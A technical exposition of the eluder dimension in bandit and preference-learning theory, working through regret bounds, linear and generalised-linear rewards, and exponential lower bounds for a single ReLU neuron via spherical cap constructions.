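# The eluder dimension of neural network reward classes: when it is finite, when it explodes, and what that means for preference-learning guarantees

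## What the eluder dimension measures and how it enters a regret bound

The eluder dimension measures the complexity of a set of functions by how many observations a learner may need before any two functions in the set that agree on the past must also agree on the next case. Russo and Van Roy introduced it in 2013, in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, for problems where a learner picks actions one at a time and sees only the reward of the action it picked. Researchers who study reinforcement learning theory and learning from human preferences have used it heavily since. Many of their guarantees hold for "general" reward functions and include the eluder dimension inside a square root. The dimension is small for linear rewards but can be enormous for neural networks, in which case the guarantee may be empty.

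The eluder dimension gets its name from Russo and Van Roy's example of a politician who tries to hide her true position from a group of reporters. Each statement she makes must be one that doesn't follow from her earlier statements. The eluder dimension is roughly the number of statements she can make before the reporters work out her position.

### The bandit problem

A *bandit problem* runs for T rounds. In round t the learner chooses an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ, which equals f\*(aₜ) plus random noise. The function f\* is fixed but unknown to the learner, who never sees what rewards the other actions would have given. The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives drug doses, prices and routes through a network as examples of actions. An action can also be a user's prompt paired with a reply, in which case the prompt in each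 round limits which actions are available.

*Regret* is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best action:

Regret = Σₜ ( maxₐ f\*(a) − f\*(aₜ) ).

A learner that picks at random loses a constant amount per round on average, so its regret grows in proportion to T. A good learner has regret of order √T, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

If the reward of one action gives no information about the reward of any other, the learner has to try them all, and the best possible regret is of order √(number of actions × T). This bound is useless when there are infinitely many actions. The usual solution is to assume that f\* belongs to a known *reward class* F, such as all linear functions with weights below some size, or all networks of a given architecture. The learner can then use one observation to learn something about actions it has never tried.

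### Preferences instead of rewards

People often find it easier to choose between two things than to give either of them a score. In the preference version of the problem the learner therefore picks a pair of actions (x, x′), a *duel*, and sees only which of the two won. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, work with the standard assumption about how rewards produce such choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

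P(x beats x′) = σ( f\*(x) − f\*(x′) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two items have equal rewards, each wins half of their duels. An item whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of duels, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88%. Only the difference in rewards matters, so adding a constant to every reward has no observable effect.

The definition of regret needs a small adjustment because the learner now plays two actions at once. *Average regret* compares the best action's reward with the mean reward of the pair, and *weak regret* compares it with the higher reward of the two. Weak regret is never larger than average regret, so a bound on average regret also bounds weak regret.

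### Optimism with a confidence set

The algorithm behind most of these bounds is called upper confidence bound (UCB), and it is easiest to describe for direct rewards. Before each round, the learner does three things.

1. It finds the function f̂ₜ in F with the smallest total squared error on the rewards so far.
2. It keeps every function that stays close to f̂ₜ on the actions already played. The *confidence set* Fₜ holds all f in F with Σᵢ (f(aᵢ) − f̂ₜ(aᵢ))² ≤ β, where i runs over the past rounds.
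3. It plays the action with the highest reward under the most favourable function in Fₜ.

The third step uses optimism. Either the optimistic guess was right and the learner gets a good reward, or it was wrong and the learner learns something about an action it understood poorly.

The radius β has to be large enough for the true f\* to stay inside the set. Russo and Van Roy derive it by comparing squared errors. For any one function f, with probability at least 1 − δ, f can fit the noisy data better than f\* only if the sum of their squared differences is less than 8η² log(1/δ), where η measures the size of the noise. The learner does not know in advance which function will fit best, so this has to hold for all of them at once. For a finite class F, that changes log(1/δ) to log(|F|/δ).

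For an infinite class, the *covering number* N(F, α) replaces |F|. It is the smallest number of functions such that every function in F lies within α of one of them at every action. With this change, β becomes about 8η² log(N(F, α)/δ) plus a small correction for rounding. The logarithm keeps β manageable for quite rich classes. Russo and Van Roy note that if p parameters between 0 and 1 determine the reward, and the reward changes by at most L times the change in the parameters, then log N(F, α) is at most p·log(1 + L/α). A neural network with bounded weights and inputs meets these conditions, so log N grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

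### The definition

Once the learner has tried some actions, does it know what the next one will pay? To make this precise, call an action a *ε-dependent* on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of functions f and g in F with

√( Σᵢ (f(aᵢ) − g(aᵢ))² ) ≤ ε

also satisfies f(a) − g(a) ≤ ε. Near-agreement on the list forces near-agreement at a. If this fails, a is *ε-independent* of the list: two functions in the class nearly agree on everything so far and still differ by more than ε at a.

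The *eluder dimension* dim(F, ε) is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some single scale ε′ ≥ ε, each action is ε′-independent of the ones before it. Allowing scales larger than ε ensures that the dimension never decreases as ε shrinks, which the regret proof uses. For linear functions at scale zero, ε-independence is ordinary linear independence, which is where the word "dimension" comes from.

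Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, define a second version that fixes one base function f\* and requires every comparison to include it. The dimension of the class is the largest value over all choices of f\*. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, adopt this version and point out that it is never larger than the original, which lets both functions change from step to step. Any lower bound for the fixed-base version therefore also holds for the original. The fixed-base version is still enough to analyse optimism, because the learner's regret comes from the gap between some plausible function and the true one.

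### A table of three actions

The difference between the two versions shows up in a very small example. Take three actions, four candidate rewards and ε = 0.4.

| Action | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

All gaps in the table are 0, ½ or 1, so at this scale "nearly agree" means "agree exactly".

Under the original definition, the order A, B, C gives a sequence of length 3. Action A is independent of the empty list because f₁ and f₃ differ by 1 at A. Action B is independent of A because f₃ and f₄ both equal 1 at A and differ by 1 at B. Action C is independent of A and B because f₁ and f₂ match on both and differ at C. Two functions that differ by more than ε at an action do not nearly agree on any list that contains it, so no action can appear twice. The sequence therefore cannot be longer, and the dimension is 3.

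When f₁ is the fixed base, f₃ and f₄ drop out after the first action, whichever it is, because they differ from f₁ by at least ½ at every action. That leaves only f₂, which can produce one more surprise, at C, so the longest sequence has length 2, for example A and then C. Each of the other three functions also has only one other function close to it, so the longest sequence has the same length for every base, and the fixed-base dimension is 2. Both counts stay the same at every scale below 1.

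The original definition gives a larger value because it counts two disagreements that no learner could encounter in one run. The disagreement at B is between f₃ and f₄, which remain candidates only if A's reward was 1, while the one at C is between f₁ and f₂, which remain candidates only if A's reward was 0. With the fixed base, the definition can't count both.

### From confidence width to regret

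The *width* wₜ(a) of the confidence set Fₜ at an action a is the largest minus the smallest value that functions in Fₜ take at a. The regret bound follows from the widths in three steps. The constants below are for the original definition and come from *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013), which contains the full proofs.

**Width bounds regret.** Suppose f\* is in Fₜ. The best action's true reward is at most its optimistic estimate, which is at most the optimistic estimate for aₜ, since the learner chose the action with the highest one. The true reward of aₜ is at least the lowest value that any function in Fₜ assigns to it. Hence the regret in round t is at most the difference between the highest and lowest values for aₜ, which is the width wₜ(aₜ). This bound depends only on uncertainty about the action the learner plays, and playing an action reduces that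 uncertainty.

**Few rounds can be wide.** Write D for dim(F, ε). The claim is that the width at the chosen action exceeds ε in at most

(4β/ε² + 1) · D

rounds. The proof is a pigeonhole argument with two counts that pull against each other.

If the width exceeds ε in round t, two functions f and g in the confidence set differ by more than ε at aₜ. Each lies within √β of f̂ₜ on past data, so by the triangle inequality they lie within 2√β of each other, and their squared differences over all past actions sum to at most 4β. If aₜ is ε-dependent on K disjoint groups of past actions, the squared differences between f and g must sum to more than ε² on each group, since otherwise f and g would differ by at most ε at aₜ. Adding up the groups gives Kε² < 4β, so an action whose width exceeds ε is ε-dependent on fewer than 4β/ε² disjoint groups.

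The other count uses only the actions from wide rounds. We sort them, in order, into K bins, placing each action in a bin where it is ε-independent of the actions already there. The eluder dimension limits the length of such a sequence, so each bin holds at most D actions. If there are more than K·D wide rounds, some action fits in no bin, so it is ε-dependent on the actions in each of the K bins. But K must stay below 4β/ε², and rearranging gives the claim.

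The 1/ε² factor comes from noise. Halving the tolerated width ε multiplies the number of wide rounds by about four, just as halving the error of an estimated average takes about four times as many samples.

**Adding up.** Sort the widths from largest to smallest. If the k-th largest exceeds some level ε′ ≥ ε, then at least k rounds exceed ε′, so k is at most (4β/ε′² + 1)·D. Solving for ε′ shows that, for k > D, the k-th largest width is at most 2√(βD/(k − D)), unless it is already below ε. The first D widths cost at most C each, where C is the range of the rewards. The small ones cost at most εT together. The sum of 1/√j for j up to T is at most 2√T, and so

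Regret ≤ εT + C·D + 4√(D·β·T).

Russo and Van Roy set ε to 1/T or smaller, which makes the first term negligible. The same widths also bound the regret of Thompson sampling, which plays each action with the probability that it is the best one. That bound applies to regret averaged over the learner's prior beliefs.

With C = 1, β = 20, D = 50 and a million rounds, the last term of the bound is about 126,000, or 0.13 per round. The bound improves on the trivial regret of T only once T is larger than roughly 16·D·β, which is 16,000 rounds in this example.

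Much the same argument works for preference feedback, with some changes in detail. The learner never sees a reward, so it cannot fit rewards by least squares. Ben Yahmed and colleagues instead build their confidence set from the log loss, the usual loss for predicting a yes or a no. The radius is again of the order of a log covering number. They define the width ωₜ(x, x′) as the largest disagreement within the confidence set about the difference f(x) − f(x′). Their learner plays the pair with the highest value of f̂ₜ(x) + f̂ₜ(x′) + ωₜ(x, x′). A short calculation, comparing this pair with the pairs that swap one member for the best action, shows that the average regret of the two actions played is at most ωₜ at the chosen pair. The rest of the proof counts wide rounds as before, with pairs as the actions and reward differences as the functions.

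The squares in the definition are specific to squared error. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2025), in *Eluder dimension: localise it!*, use a version with absolute values that can be applied to other losses. They note that applying it to squared functions at scale ε² recovers the original. For preferences, the guarantee also depends on the slope of the logistic function σ, known as the *link*. Near the flat ends of its curve, a change in the reward difference barely changes the win probability, so a duel reveals little. Many published bounds therefore contain a constant κ, the inverse of the link's smallest slope over the possible reward differences. It is about 5 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it grows like e^(2S) when they lie between −S and S.

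### Two numbers, two questions

The bound contains the product of D and β. The covering number inside β reflects whether the learner can estimate the function without fitting noise, which is the usual concern in statistics. The eluder dimension D reflects whether the data so far determine the reward of the next action. A class can have a small covering number and still have an eluder dimension so large that the bound is useless.

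Suppose there are n actions, exactly one has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, and F contains one function for each possible location of the rewarding action. The class has n functions, so log |F| is log n, which is under 14 for a million actions. Predicting the rewards of random actions is easy, since guessing 0 every time is wrong for only one action in n. But a bandit learner has to find the rewarding action, and each failed attempt rules out only one location, so with a million actions it needs about half a million tries on average. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* uses nearly the same class to show that no bound of the form √(T log |F|) can hold for bandits in general. The eluder dimension does reflect this difficulty, since it is n if the class also includes the function that is 0 everywhere, and n − 1 without it.

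Russo and Van Roy use this example to explain why the VC dimension, the standard measure for yes-or-no prediction, is also inadequate. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Here it equals 1, because a single observation could reveal everything if the learner happens to hit the prize. But exploration needs observations that reveal something whatever the outcome.

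### Three ways of not staying finite

Authors sometimes write that a class has "unbounded" eluder dimension, and this can mean three quite different things for the regret bound.

The dimension can be infinite at a fixed scale. This happens when the actions are all the numbers between 0 and 1 and the prize is at one of them. For any ε below 1, every untried number could still hold the prize, so the bound is vacuous for every T. This problem is in fact impossible, because, as Russo and Van Roy observe, every algorithm has expected regret T if the prize is equally likely to be anywhere. But an infinite dimension alone does not prove that a problem is impossible, since the dimension appears in an upper bound for particular algorithms. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* shows that optimism can do exponentially worse than the best method. According to Li and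 colleagues, linear classifiers, which answer yes on one side of a plane and no on the other, also have infinite dimension.

The dimension can also be finite at every scale and grow without limit only as ε goes to 0. For linear rewards it grows like d·log(R/ε), which barely weakens the bound. Faster growth weakens it more. If the dimension grows like ε^(−q), shrinking ε reduces the first term of the bound but increases the last. Ignoring β, the best choice is ε = T^(−1/(q+2)), which gives regret of order T^((q+1)/(q+2)). For q = 2 this is T^(3/4), which is worse than √T but still guarantees that average regret goes to 0 as T grows.

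The third possibility is that the dimension is finite at each scale but exponential in the input dimension d. Li and colleagues prove this for a single ReLU neuron, a linear function with its negative values cut off at zero. The regret bound still holds, and average loss still goes to zero eventually, but with β = 20 and D = 10¹⁰ the guarantee takes effect only after about 3 × 10¹² rounds. The bound is weaker still if the exponent q grows with d. At q = 20 the bound on regret is of order T^(21/22), so the bound on average loss per round falls to a tenth only when T reaches about 10²².

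## Linear rewards and strictly increasing activations

A linear reward is a weighted sum f(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩, where x is the vector of d numbers describing an action, θ is the vector of weights and ⟨·, ·⟩ is the inner product. If inputs have length at most 1 and weight vectors have length at most R, the eluder dimension is of order d·log(R/ε), which is small enough to make the regret bound useful. Russo and Van Roy proved the first version of this upper bound in 2013, and Li and colleagues give a slightly sharper one with explicit constants.

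### Counting surprises with a determinant

The proof tracks how thoroughly the data have tested each direction in the input space. After inputs x₁, …, xₙ, define the data matrix

V = λI + Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ, with λ = ε²/(4R²).

For a unit vector u, uᵀVu equals λ plus the sum of ⟨u, xⱼ⟩² over the past inputs xⱼ. This value is large if past inputs had large components along u and close to λ if they had almost none. The determinant of V is the product of these values along the matrix's d principal axes, so it summarises all directions in one number.

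Suppose the next input x is ε-independent of the earlier ones. Then some weight vector θ gives nearly the same rewards as the base θ\* on the earlier inputs, but its reward at x differs by more than ε. Let w = θ − θ\*.

1. Near-agreement on the past means that Σⱼ ⟨w, xⱼ⟩² ≤ ε². Since w has length at most 2R, the λ term adds at most another ε², so wᵀVw ≤ 2ε².
2. The surprise at x means that ⟨w, x⟩² > ε². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ⟨w, x⟩² ≤ (wᵀVw)(xᵀV⁻¹x), so xᵀV⁻¹x must exceed 1/2.
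3. Adding x to the data multiplies the determinant by exactly 1 + xᵀV⁻¹x, which is more than 3/2.

After m surprises the determinant has grown by a factor of at least (3/2)^m. But it cannot keep growing that fast. Each input has length at most 1, so it adds at most 1 to the sum of the values along the principal axes, and for a given sum the product is largest when all d values are equal. Comparing the two estimates gives

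(3/2)^(m/d) ≤ 1 + (4R²/ε²)·(m/d).

The left side is exponential in m/d and the right side is linear, so m/d cannot be much larger than log(R/ε). Li and colleagues give an explicit bound of about 4.7·d·ln(24R²/ε²), which is about 590 when d = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.01.

### The matching lower bound

Li and colleagues show that no proof can remove the logarithm, using a construction they credit to Mahajan and Lovett. In a one-coordinate example with R = 1, ε = 0.01 and a base function of zero, the seven inputs are 1/64, 1/32, 1/16 and so on up to 1, each twice the one before. For each input, there is a weight that makes its reward slightly more than ε. The same weight gives half that reward at the previous input, a quarter at the one before, and so on. The squares of these earlier rewards add up to less than a third of the square of the new one, so each input is independent of those before it.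 Repeating the list along each of ten coordinates gives 70 independent points, and in general the count is of order d·log(R/ε).

The logarithm depends on the order of the inputs. If the longest input comes first, a weight whose output there is at most ε has an even smaller output on the shorter ones, so only one point per coordinate is independent. The eluder dimension is defined by the worst order, in which the least informative inputs come first.

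This adds very little to the regret. The log covering number of a linear class is also of order d, up to logarithms, so the product D·β in the regret bound is of order d² and the bound is of order d√T. The bound is almost the same for preferences, because the difference between the rewards of x and x′ is ⟨θ, x − x′⟩, which is again linear, with inputs of length at most 2. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a lower bound of order d√T for duels with linear rewards, so no algorithm can do much better.

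The inputs can be raw data or any other fixed list of features, such as the outputs of a network's frozen earlier layers, and d is then the number of features. Polynomials of limited degree are also covered if each product of inputs counts as a feature. For quadratic functions of p features, Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, obtain a bound of order p² up to logarithms, in line with the p² weights such a function has.

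### Bending the line

A *generalised linear* reward passes the weighted sum through a fixed increasing function g, called the activation:

f(x) = g(⟨θ, x⟩).

The weighted sums all lie between −R and R. If the slope of g on that range stays between two positive numbers, μ and L, then two sums that differ by δ give rewards that differ by at least μδ and at most Lδ.

The determinant argument still works, but each step of it loses something. Rewards that nearly agree on the past now guarantee only that Σⱼ ⟨w, xⱼ⟩² ≤ ε²/μ², since a shallow slope may have hidden larger differences. At the new input, a reward difference of more than ε requires a difference of only ε/L in the weighted sums, since a steep slope may have magnified it. With λ adjusted to match, each surprise multiplies the determinant by at least 1 + μ²/(2L²) instead of 3/2. When μ is much smaller than L this factor is barely above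 1, and many more surprises fit under the same ceiling. Li and colleagues obtain a bound of order

d·(L/μ)²·log(RL/ε).

The extra factor can be large for the *leaky ReLU*, a common neural network activation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant α. Its slope is 1 above zero and α below, so a single neuron with this activation has L = 1 and μ = α. The neuron's eluder dimension is at most of order d·α^(−2)·log(R/ε).

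With α = 0.01, the factor is 10,000, so the bound on the dimension in the earlier example with ten inputs rises from 590 to about 5.9 million. If β = 20 and rewards range over an interval of length 1, the regret bound improves on the trivial one only after about 1.9 billion rounds, compared with about 190,000 for linear rewards. As α goes to 0, the activation becomes the ordinary ReLU and the bound on the dimension goes to infinity, although the dimension of a ReLU neuron at a fixed scale is finite.

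### Whether the squared ratio is necessary

The dimension could be far smaller than the upper bound of 5.9 million. When Li and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no proof that the factor (L/μ)² was needed.

Bakhtiari and colleagues have since given a partial answer for smooth activations such as the logistic curve. They measure disagreement by the expected excess loss of a prediction, and prove that the resulting eluder dimension grows with L/μ, the ratio of the largest slope to the smallest. For the logistic curve, their lower bound contains the factor exp(min(R, d − 1)/4300), while (L/μ)² grows roughly like e^(2R). Both are exponential, but the first exponent is thousands of times smaller, so the right power of L/μ for the logistic curve remains unsettled. Their theorem does not cover the leaky ReLU, because it assumes an activation without a kink.

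Their construction uses many inputs that share one component and whose remaining parts are nearly perpendicular to one another. They adapt it from *On the Performance of Thompson Sampling on Logistic Bandits* (Dong, Ma and Van Roy, 2019). A similar short calculation, which is in neither paper, settles the leaky ReLU case when d is large enough.

Let u and v be unit vectors in the last d − 1 coordinates. The inputs are x_v = (1, v)/√2, the base weights are θ\* = √2·ε·(−1, 0), and each u gives alternative weights θ_u = √2·ε·(−1, 2u). Each θ_u has length about 3.2ε, so it is allowed if ε is at most R/4. The weighted sum at x_v is −ε under θ\* and ε·(2⟨u, v⟩ − 1) under θ_u.

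- At its own input, where v = u, the sum under θ_u is +ε. The reward is ε there, against −αε under the base, so the two differ by more than ε.
- At any other input with ⟨u, v⟩ ≤ 1/2, both sums are on the shallow side, and the rewards differ by only 2αε·⟨u, v⟩.

To see how many inputs can share this arrangement, we can take K sets of d − 1 perpendicular directions, rotated so that no two directions from different sets have an inner product above 1/2. By Pythagoras, the squares of ⟨u, v⟩ over one complete set add up to 1. The squared reward differences at all the other inputs therefore add up to 4α²ε²·(K − 1), which is below ε² as long as K is at most 1/(4α²). This gives about d/(4α²) independent points, so the factor 1/α² is necessary.

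With α = 0.01, there can be 2,500 sets. Random rotations can keep the sets far enough apart in 200 dimensions, which gives 500,000 independent points. The bound for a linear reward with the same 201 inputs, R = 1 and ε = 0.01 is about 11,800.

The construction needs d to be at least some multiple of log(1/α), since a low-dimensional space cannot contain so many well-separated directions. When d = 1, the factor disappears. The reward g(θx) equals x·g(θ) for positive x and |x|·g(−θ) for negative x, so the neuron is a linear function of two features, the positive and negative parts of x. Its eluder dimension is therefore of order log(R/ε) for any α.

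Even when the dimension really is of order d/α², the learning problem may be much easier than that suggests. For the leaky ReLU,

f(x) − f(−x) = (1 + α)·⟨θ, x⟩,

whichever side of zero the weighted sum falls on. A learner that can play both x and −x can therefore estimate θ about as quickly as in a linear problem. With preference feedback it can simply let the two compete, since their reward difference determines the odds. The 500,000 points form a bad sequence only for a learner that keeps choosing inputs on the shallow side.

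Dong and colleagues found that the available actions matter in a similar way for logistic rewards. When the action set equals the set of possible weight vectors, Thompson sampling has regret, averaged over the prior, of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, however steep the logistic curve is. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a comparable guarantee for general action sets.

### Parity functions

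The known bounds all came from linear or generalised linear structure, so Li and colleagues asked whether every class with a small eluder dimension can be rewritten in that form. They define the *generalised rank* of a class, for a given activation g, as the smallest number of features needed to write every function in the class as g(⟨w, φ(x)⟩). All functions share the same features φ(x) and differ only in their weights w, and the lengths of both vectors must stay within fixed limits.

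The choice of activation can greatly change this number. No finite list of features can express all the rewards e^(θx), with x and θ both between 0 and 1, as linear functions. But with the exponential as the activation, one feature is enough, and its slope lies between 1 and e. The factor (L/μ)² is then about 7.4, so these rewards have a small eluder dimension despite their infinite linear rank.

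No increasing activation helps with *parity functions*. Their input is a list of d signs, each +1 or −1. A parity function multiplies the signs at a fixed set of positions, so it returns +1 if an even number of them are negative and −1 otherwise. There are 2^d such functions, one for each set of positions, and changing any one sign in the set reverses the output.

The parity functions nevertheless have eluder dimension at most d. A parity function's value at the position-by-position product of two inputs is the product of its values at those inputs. Hence any two parity functions that agree on a list of inputs also agree on every product of inputs from that list. Because the values are +1 or −1, near-agreement at any scale below 2 is exact agreement. Two functions that agree on the earlier inputs can therefore differ on a new one only if it is not a product of earlier inputs, which can happen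 at most d times. The functions are linear in arithmetic modulo 2, where each sign becomes a 0 or a 1 and multiplying signs becomes adding bits.

A generalised linear model cannot use that hidden linearity because it works with real numbers. If such a model reproduced every parity function, a cutoff on its weighted sums would separate the +1s from the −1s with a flat boundary. Forster proved in 2002 that this separation requires at least 2^(d/2) dimensions, and Li and colleagues deduce that a generalised linear model with any monotone activation needs at least 2^(d/2) − 1. For d = 40, the eluder dimension is at most 40, while a generalised linear representation needs more than a million features.

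This class is trivial as a plain bandit problem, because the input with no negative signs earns the maximum reward under every parity function. The count matters when each round offers only some of the inputs, as when a user's prompt limits the possible replies. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, concludes from related examples that guarantees based on the eluder dimension apply far beyond linear and generalised linear models. Parities are about as far from linear, in the ordinary sense, as functions of d signs can be, so nonlinearity alone cannot explain why a neural network's eluder dimension is large.

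## A single ReLU neuron

A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative result by zero:

f(x) = relu(⟨θ, x⟩ + b), where relu(z) = max(z, 0).

Inputs have length at most 1, and the weights θ and bias b satisfy ‖θ‖² + b² ≤ R². If we treat the bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, the neuron is a generalised linear reward with d + 1 features. However, the upper bound for such rewards is infinite here because the ReLU has slope 0 below zero.

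Li and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound, so no better proof can give a bound that is polynomial in d. Dong, Yang and Ma (2022) found the same result independently in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. Both proofs use a reward that is zero almost everywhere.

### The cap construction

For a direction u of length 1 and a small height ε, define the cap reward

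f_u(x) = relu(⟨u, x⟩ − (1 − ε)).

If x also has length 1, ⟨u, x⟩ is the cosine of the angle between x and u. The reward is positive only on a small round patch of the sphere around u, where this cosine exceeds 1 − ε. The reward equals ε at the centre of the patch and falls to zero at the edge. With ε = 0.01, the edge is 8.1 degrees from the centre. The patch then covers 4.5% of all directions on a circle (d = 2), but less than one part in 10¹⁶ in 20 dimensions.

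Now take a set of unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are all at most 1 − ε, and let the base function be zero everywhere, which is the neuron with θ = 0 and b = 0. For each u in the set:

- at every other vector v in the set, ⟨u, v⟩ − (1 − ε) is zero or negative, so f_u(v) = 0 and f_u agrees exactly with the base;
- at u itself, f_u(u) = ε, so f_u differs from the base by ε.

The learner therefore cannot infer the reward at any of these vectors from the rewards at the others, however many it has tried. The definition requires a difference of more than ε, which slightly taller caps provide. The squared length of the weights and bias is 1 + (1 − ε)², so any R of at least √2 allows these functions. Li and colleagues take R = 2 and obtain other values by rescaling, since multiplying the weights and bias by a positive constant scales the reward by the same factor.

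This sequence works in any order, unlike the one for linear rewards, because f_u is zero at every other vector. So the same count also bounds the star number, a related measure that ignores order.

The learner again has to find one prize among n actions, but now a single neuron with d + 1 parameters can represent each of the n reward functions.

### How many caps fit on the sphere

For R = 2, Li and colleagues state a lower bound of (2ε)^(−d/2), while Dong and colleagues state one of order ε^(−(d−1)). The construction in fact gives a bound of order ε^(−(d−1)/2).

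A short argument by Claude Shannon provides the lower bound, and *Approximate and Exact Consistency of Histories*, a paper on quantum theory, reproduces it. Let φ be the angle with cos φ = 1 − ε. Choose directions one at a time, each at an angle of at least φ from all the earlier ones, and stop when no more fit. The caps of angle φ around the chosen directions must then cover the whole sphere, since any uncovered point could join the list. Each cap has at most half the area of a full sphere of radius sin φ, so it covers at most a fraction ½·(sin φ)^(d−1) of the unit sphere. The list must therefore contain at least 2/(sin φ)^(d−1) directions. Since sin²φ = 2ε − ε², which is less than 2ε, the number of caps is at least

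2·(2ε)^(−(d−1)/2).

Shannon's own theorem treats u and −u as the same direction, which halves the count.

The exponent comes from the shape of a cap. Two unit vectors with inner product 1 − ε are √(2ε) apart, so a cap of height ε has a radius of about √(2ε). Cutting the height by a factor of 100 therefore makes the cap only 10 times narrower. The surface of the sphere has d − 1 dimensions, so about 10^(d−1) times as many caps fit on it.

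A similar comparison of areas gives an upper limit on the number of directions. Caps of angle φ/2 around the chosen directions cannot overlap, so their total area is at most that of the sphere. For fixed d, this limit also grows like ε^(−(d−1)/2), so the exponent is right for this construction. The counts for ε = 0.01 are as follows.

| Count | d = 2 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed by Shannon's argument | 14 | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
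| Upper limit from non-overlapping caps | 44 | 8 × 10²² |
| Formula of Li and colleagues | 50 | 10¹⁷ |
| Formula of Dong and colleagues, without its constant | 100 | 10³⁸ |

At most 44 directions spaced 8.1 degrees apart fit on a circle, so the upper limit is exact there. The formula of Li and colleagues gives 50. Their proof uses the number of well-separated points in a solid ball, which has one more dimension than its surface. Dong and colleagues place the centres of the caps ε apart, but at ε = 0.01 the radius of a cap is about 14 times that distance. Neighbouring centres therefore lie deep inside each other's caps, and the value of f_u at a neighbouring centre is 99.5% of its maximum instead of zero.

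These corrections apply to the cap construction. Another sequence of inputs might be longer, and neither paper proves an upper bound for the neuron. The papers' main conclusion holds because the count is exponential in d with any of the three exponents. For comparison, a linear class with d = 20, R = 2 and ε = 0.01 has a dimension between 160 and about 1,300, according to the bounds for linear rewards.

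### Larger networks inherit the problem

Adding functions to a class cannot reduce its eluder dimension, because every sequence of surprises in the smaller class is also one in the larger class. Any network architecture that can reproduce these cap rewards therefore has an eluder dimension at least as large as the number of caps, however many extra layers or units it has.

The leaky ReLU from the previous section, with slope α below zero, avoids the exponential only as long as there is a single neuron. Dong and colleagues point out that a two-layer network of leaky ReLUs can reproduce an ordinary ReLU. Two units are enough:

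relu(z) = ( leaky(z) + α·leaky(−z) ) / (1 − α²).

The bracket equals (1 − α²)z for positive z and zero for negative z. For d = 20 and α = 0.01, the upper bound for a single leaky neuron is in the millions. With a second neuron and slightly larger weights, the dimension is at least 3 × 10¹⁶. Dong and colleagues conjecture that deeper networks have the same problem with a wider range of activations.

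### Why the dimension is still finite

The eluder dimension of a neural network class can be very large, but it is finite at every fixed scale if the weights are bounded and the inputs lie in a bounded subset of a finite-dimensional space. A short argument that appears in neither paper shows this using only a limit on how steep the functions are.

A function is *L-Lipschitz* if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L·r. A ReLU neuron whose weight vector has length at most R is R-Lipschitz. A deeper network whose activations have slope at most 1 is L-Lipschitz, with L equal to the product of the largest factors by which each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. For example, a network with three layers that each at most double a vector's length is 8-Lipschitz.

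Suppose every function in the class is L-Lipschitz on the unit ball. Divide the ball into cells of diameter at most ε/(4L). Fix some ε′ ≥ ε, and take any sequence of inputs in which each is ε′-independent of those before it.

1. When an input x is a surprise, two functions f and g in the class differ by more than ε′ at x, while their squared differences on the earlier inputs sum to at most ε′².
2. The difference f − g is 2L-Lipschitz, so it changes by at most ε/2 within a cell. At every earlier input in the same cell as x, f and g therefore still differ by more than ε′/2.
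3. Each of those inputs contributes more than ε′²/4 to the sum of squares. The total is at most ε′², so there are at most three of them.

No cell can therefore hold more than four inputs of the sequence. To count the cells, choose as many points in the ball as possible that are more than r = ε/(8L) apart. Balls of radius r around these points cover the unit ball, and each has diameter ε/(4L). Balls of radius r/2 around the same points don't overlap and fit inside a ball of radius 1 + r/2, so comparing volumes gives at most (1 + 2/r)^d points. Hence

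dim(F, ε) ≤ 4·(1 + 16L/ε)^d.

In the proof, f and g can change from step to step, so the bound holds for both the original definition of the eluder dimension and the fixed-base version. The Lipschitz bound doesn't depend on α, which is why the dimension of a single leaky neuron stays finite as α goes to 0.

With d = 20, ε = 0.01 and L = 2, the bound is about 5 × 10⁷⁰, so it is useful only for showing that the dimension is finite. A proof that uses only the Lipschitz property cannot improve it much. The class of all L-Lipschitz functions contains a narrow cone of height just over ε around every point, and about (L/ε)^d of these cones fit side by side in the ball. Each centre is independent of the others, as with the caps. A neuron cannot produce such narrow cones, which is why its caps give an exponent of only (d − 1)/2.

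The number of weights does not appear in the bound, so a wide network and a narrow one have the same bound if their Lipschitz constants are equal. The covering number in the confidence radius β, however, does depend on the number of weights. The argument extends to preferences, where the learner compares reward differences f(x) − f(x′) on pairs of inputs. A pair has 2d coordinates, and the bound becomes 4·(1 + 32L/ε)^(2d).

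### Classes with infinite dimension

Without a bound on the weights, even a neuron with one input can have infinite eluder dimension. Take the inputs 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, each halving the remaining distance to 1. For each one, some ReLU matches the zero function up to the previous input and then rises just steeply enough to exceed ε at the new one, so the sequence can continue forever. The slopes double at each step, but the rewards never go much above 2ε on inputs up to 1, so bounding the rewards alone does not make the dimension finite.

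The eluder dimension is also infinite when the input has infinitely many dimensions, even if the weights are bounded. An infinite list of perpendicular unit vectors has pairwise inner products of 0, so the cap construction applies to the whole list. Linear rewards have infinite eluder dimension here too, since the weight on each perpendicular direction can't be inferred from rewards observed along the others.

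### Every algorithm needs exponentially many rounds

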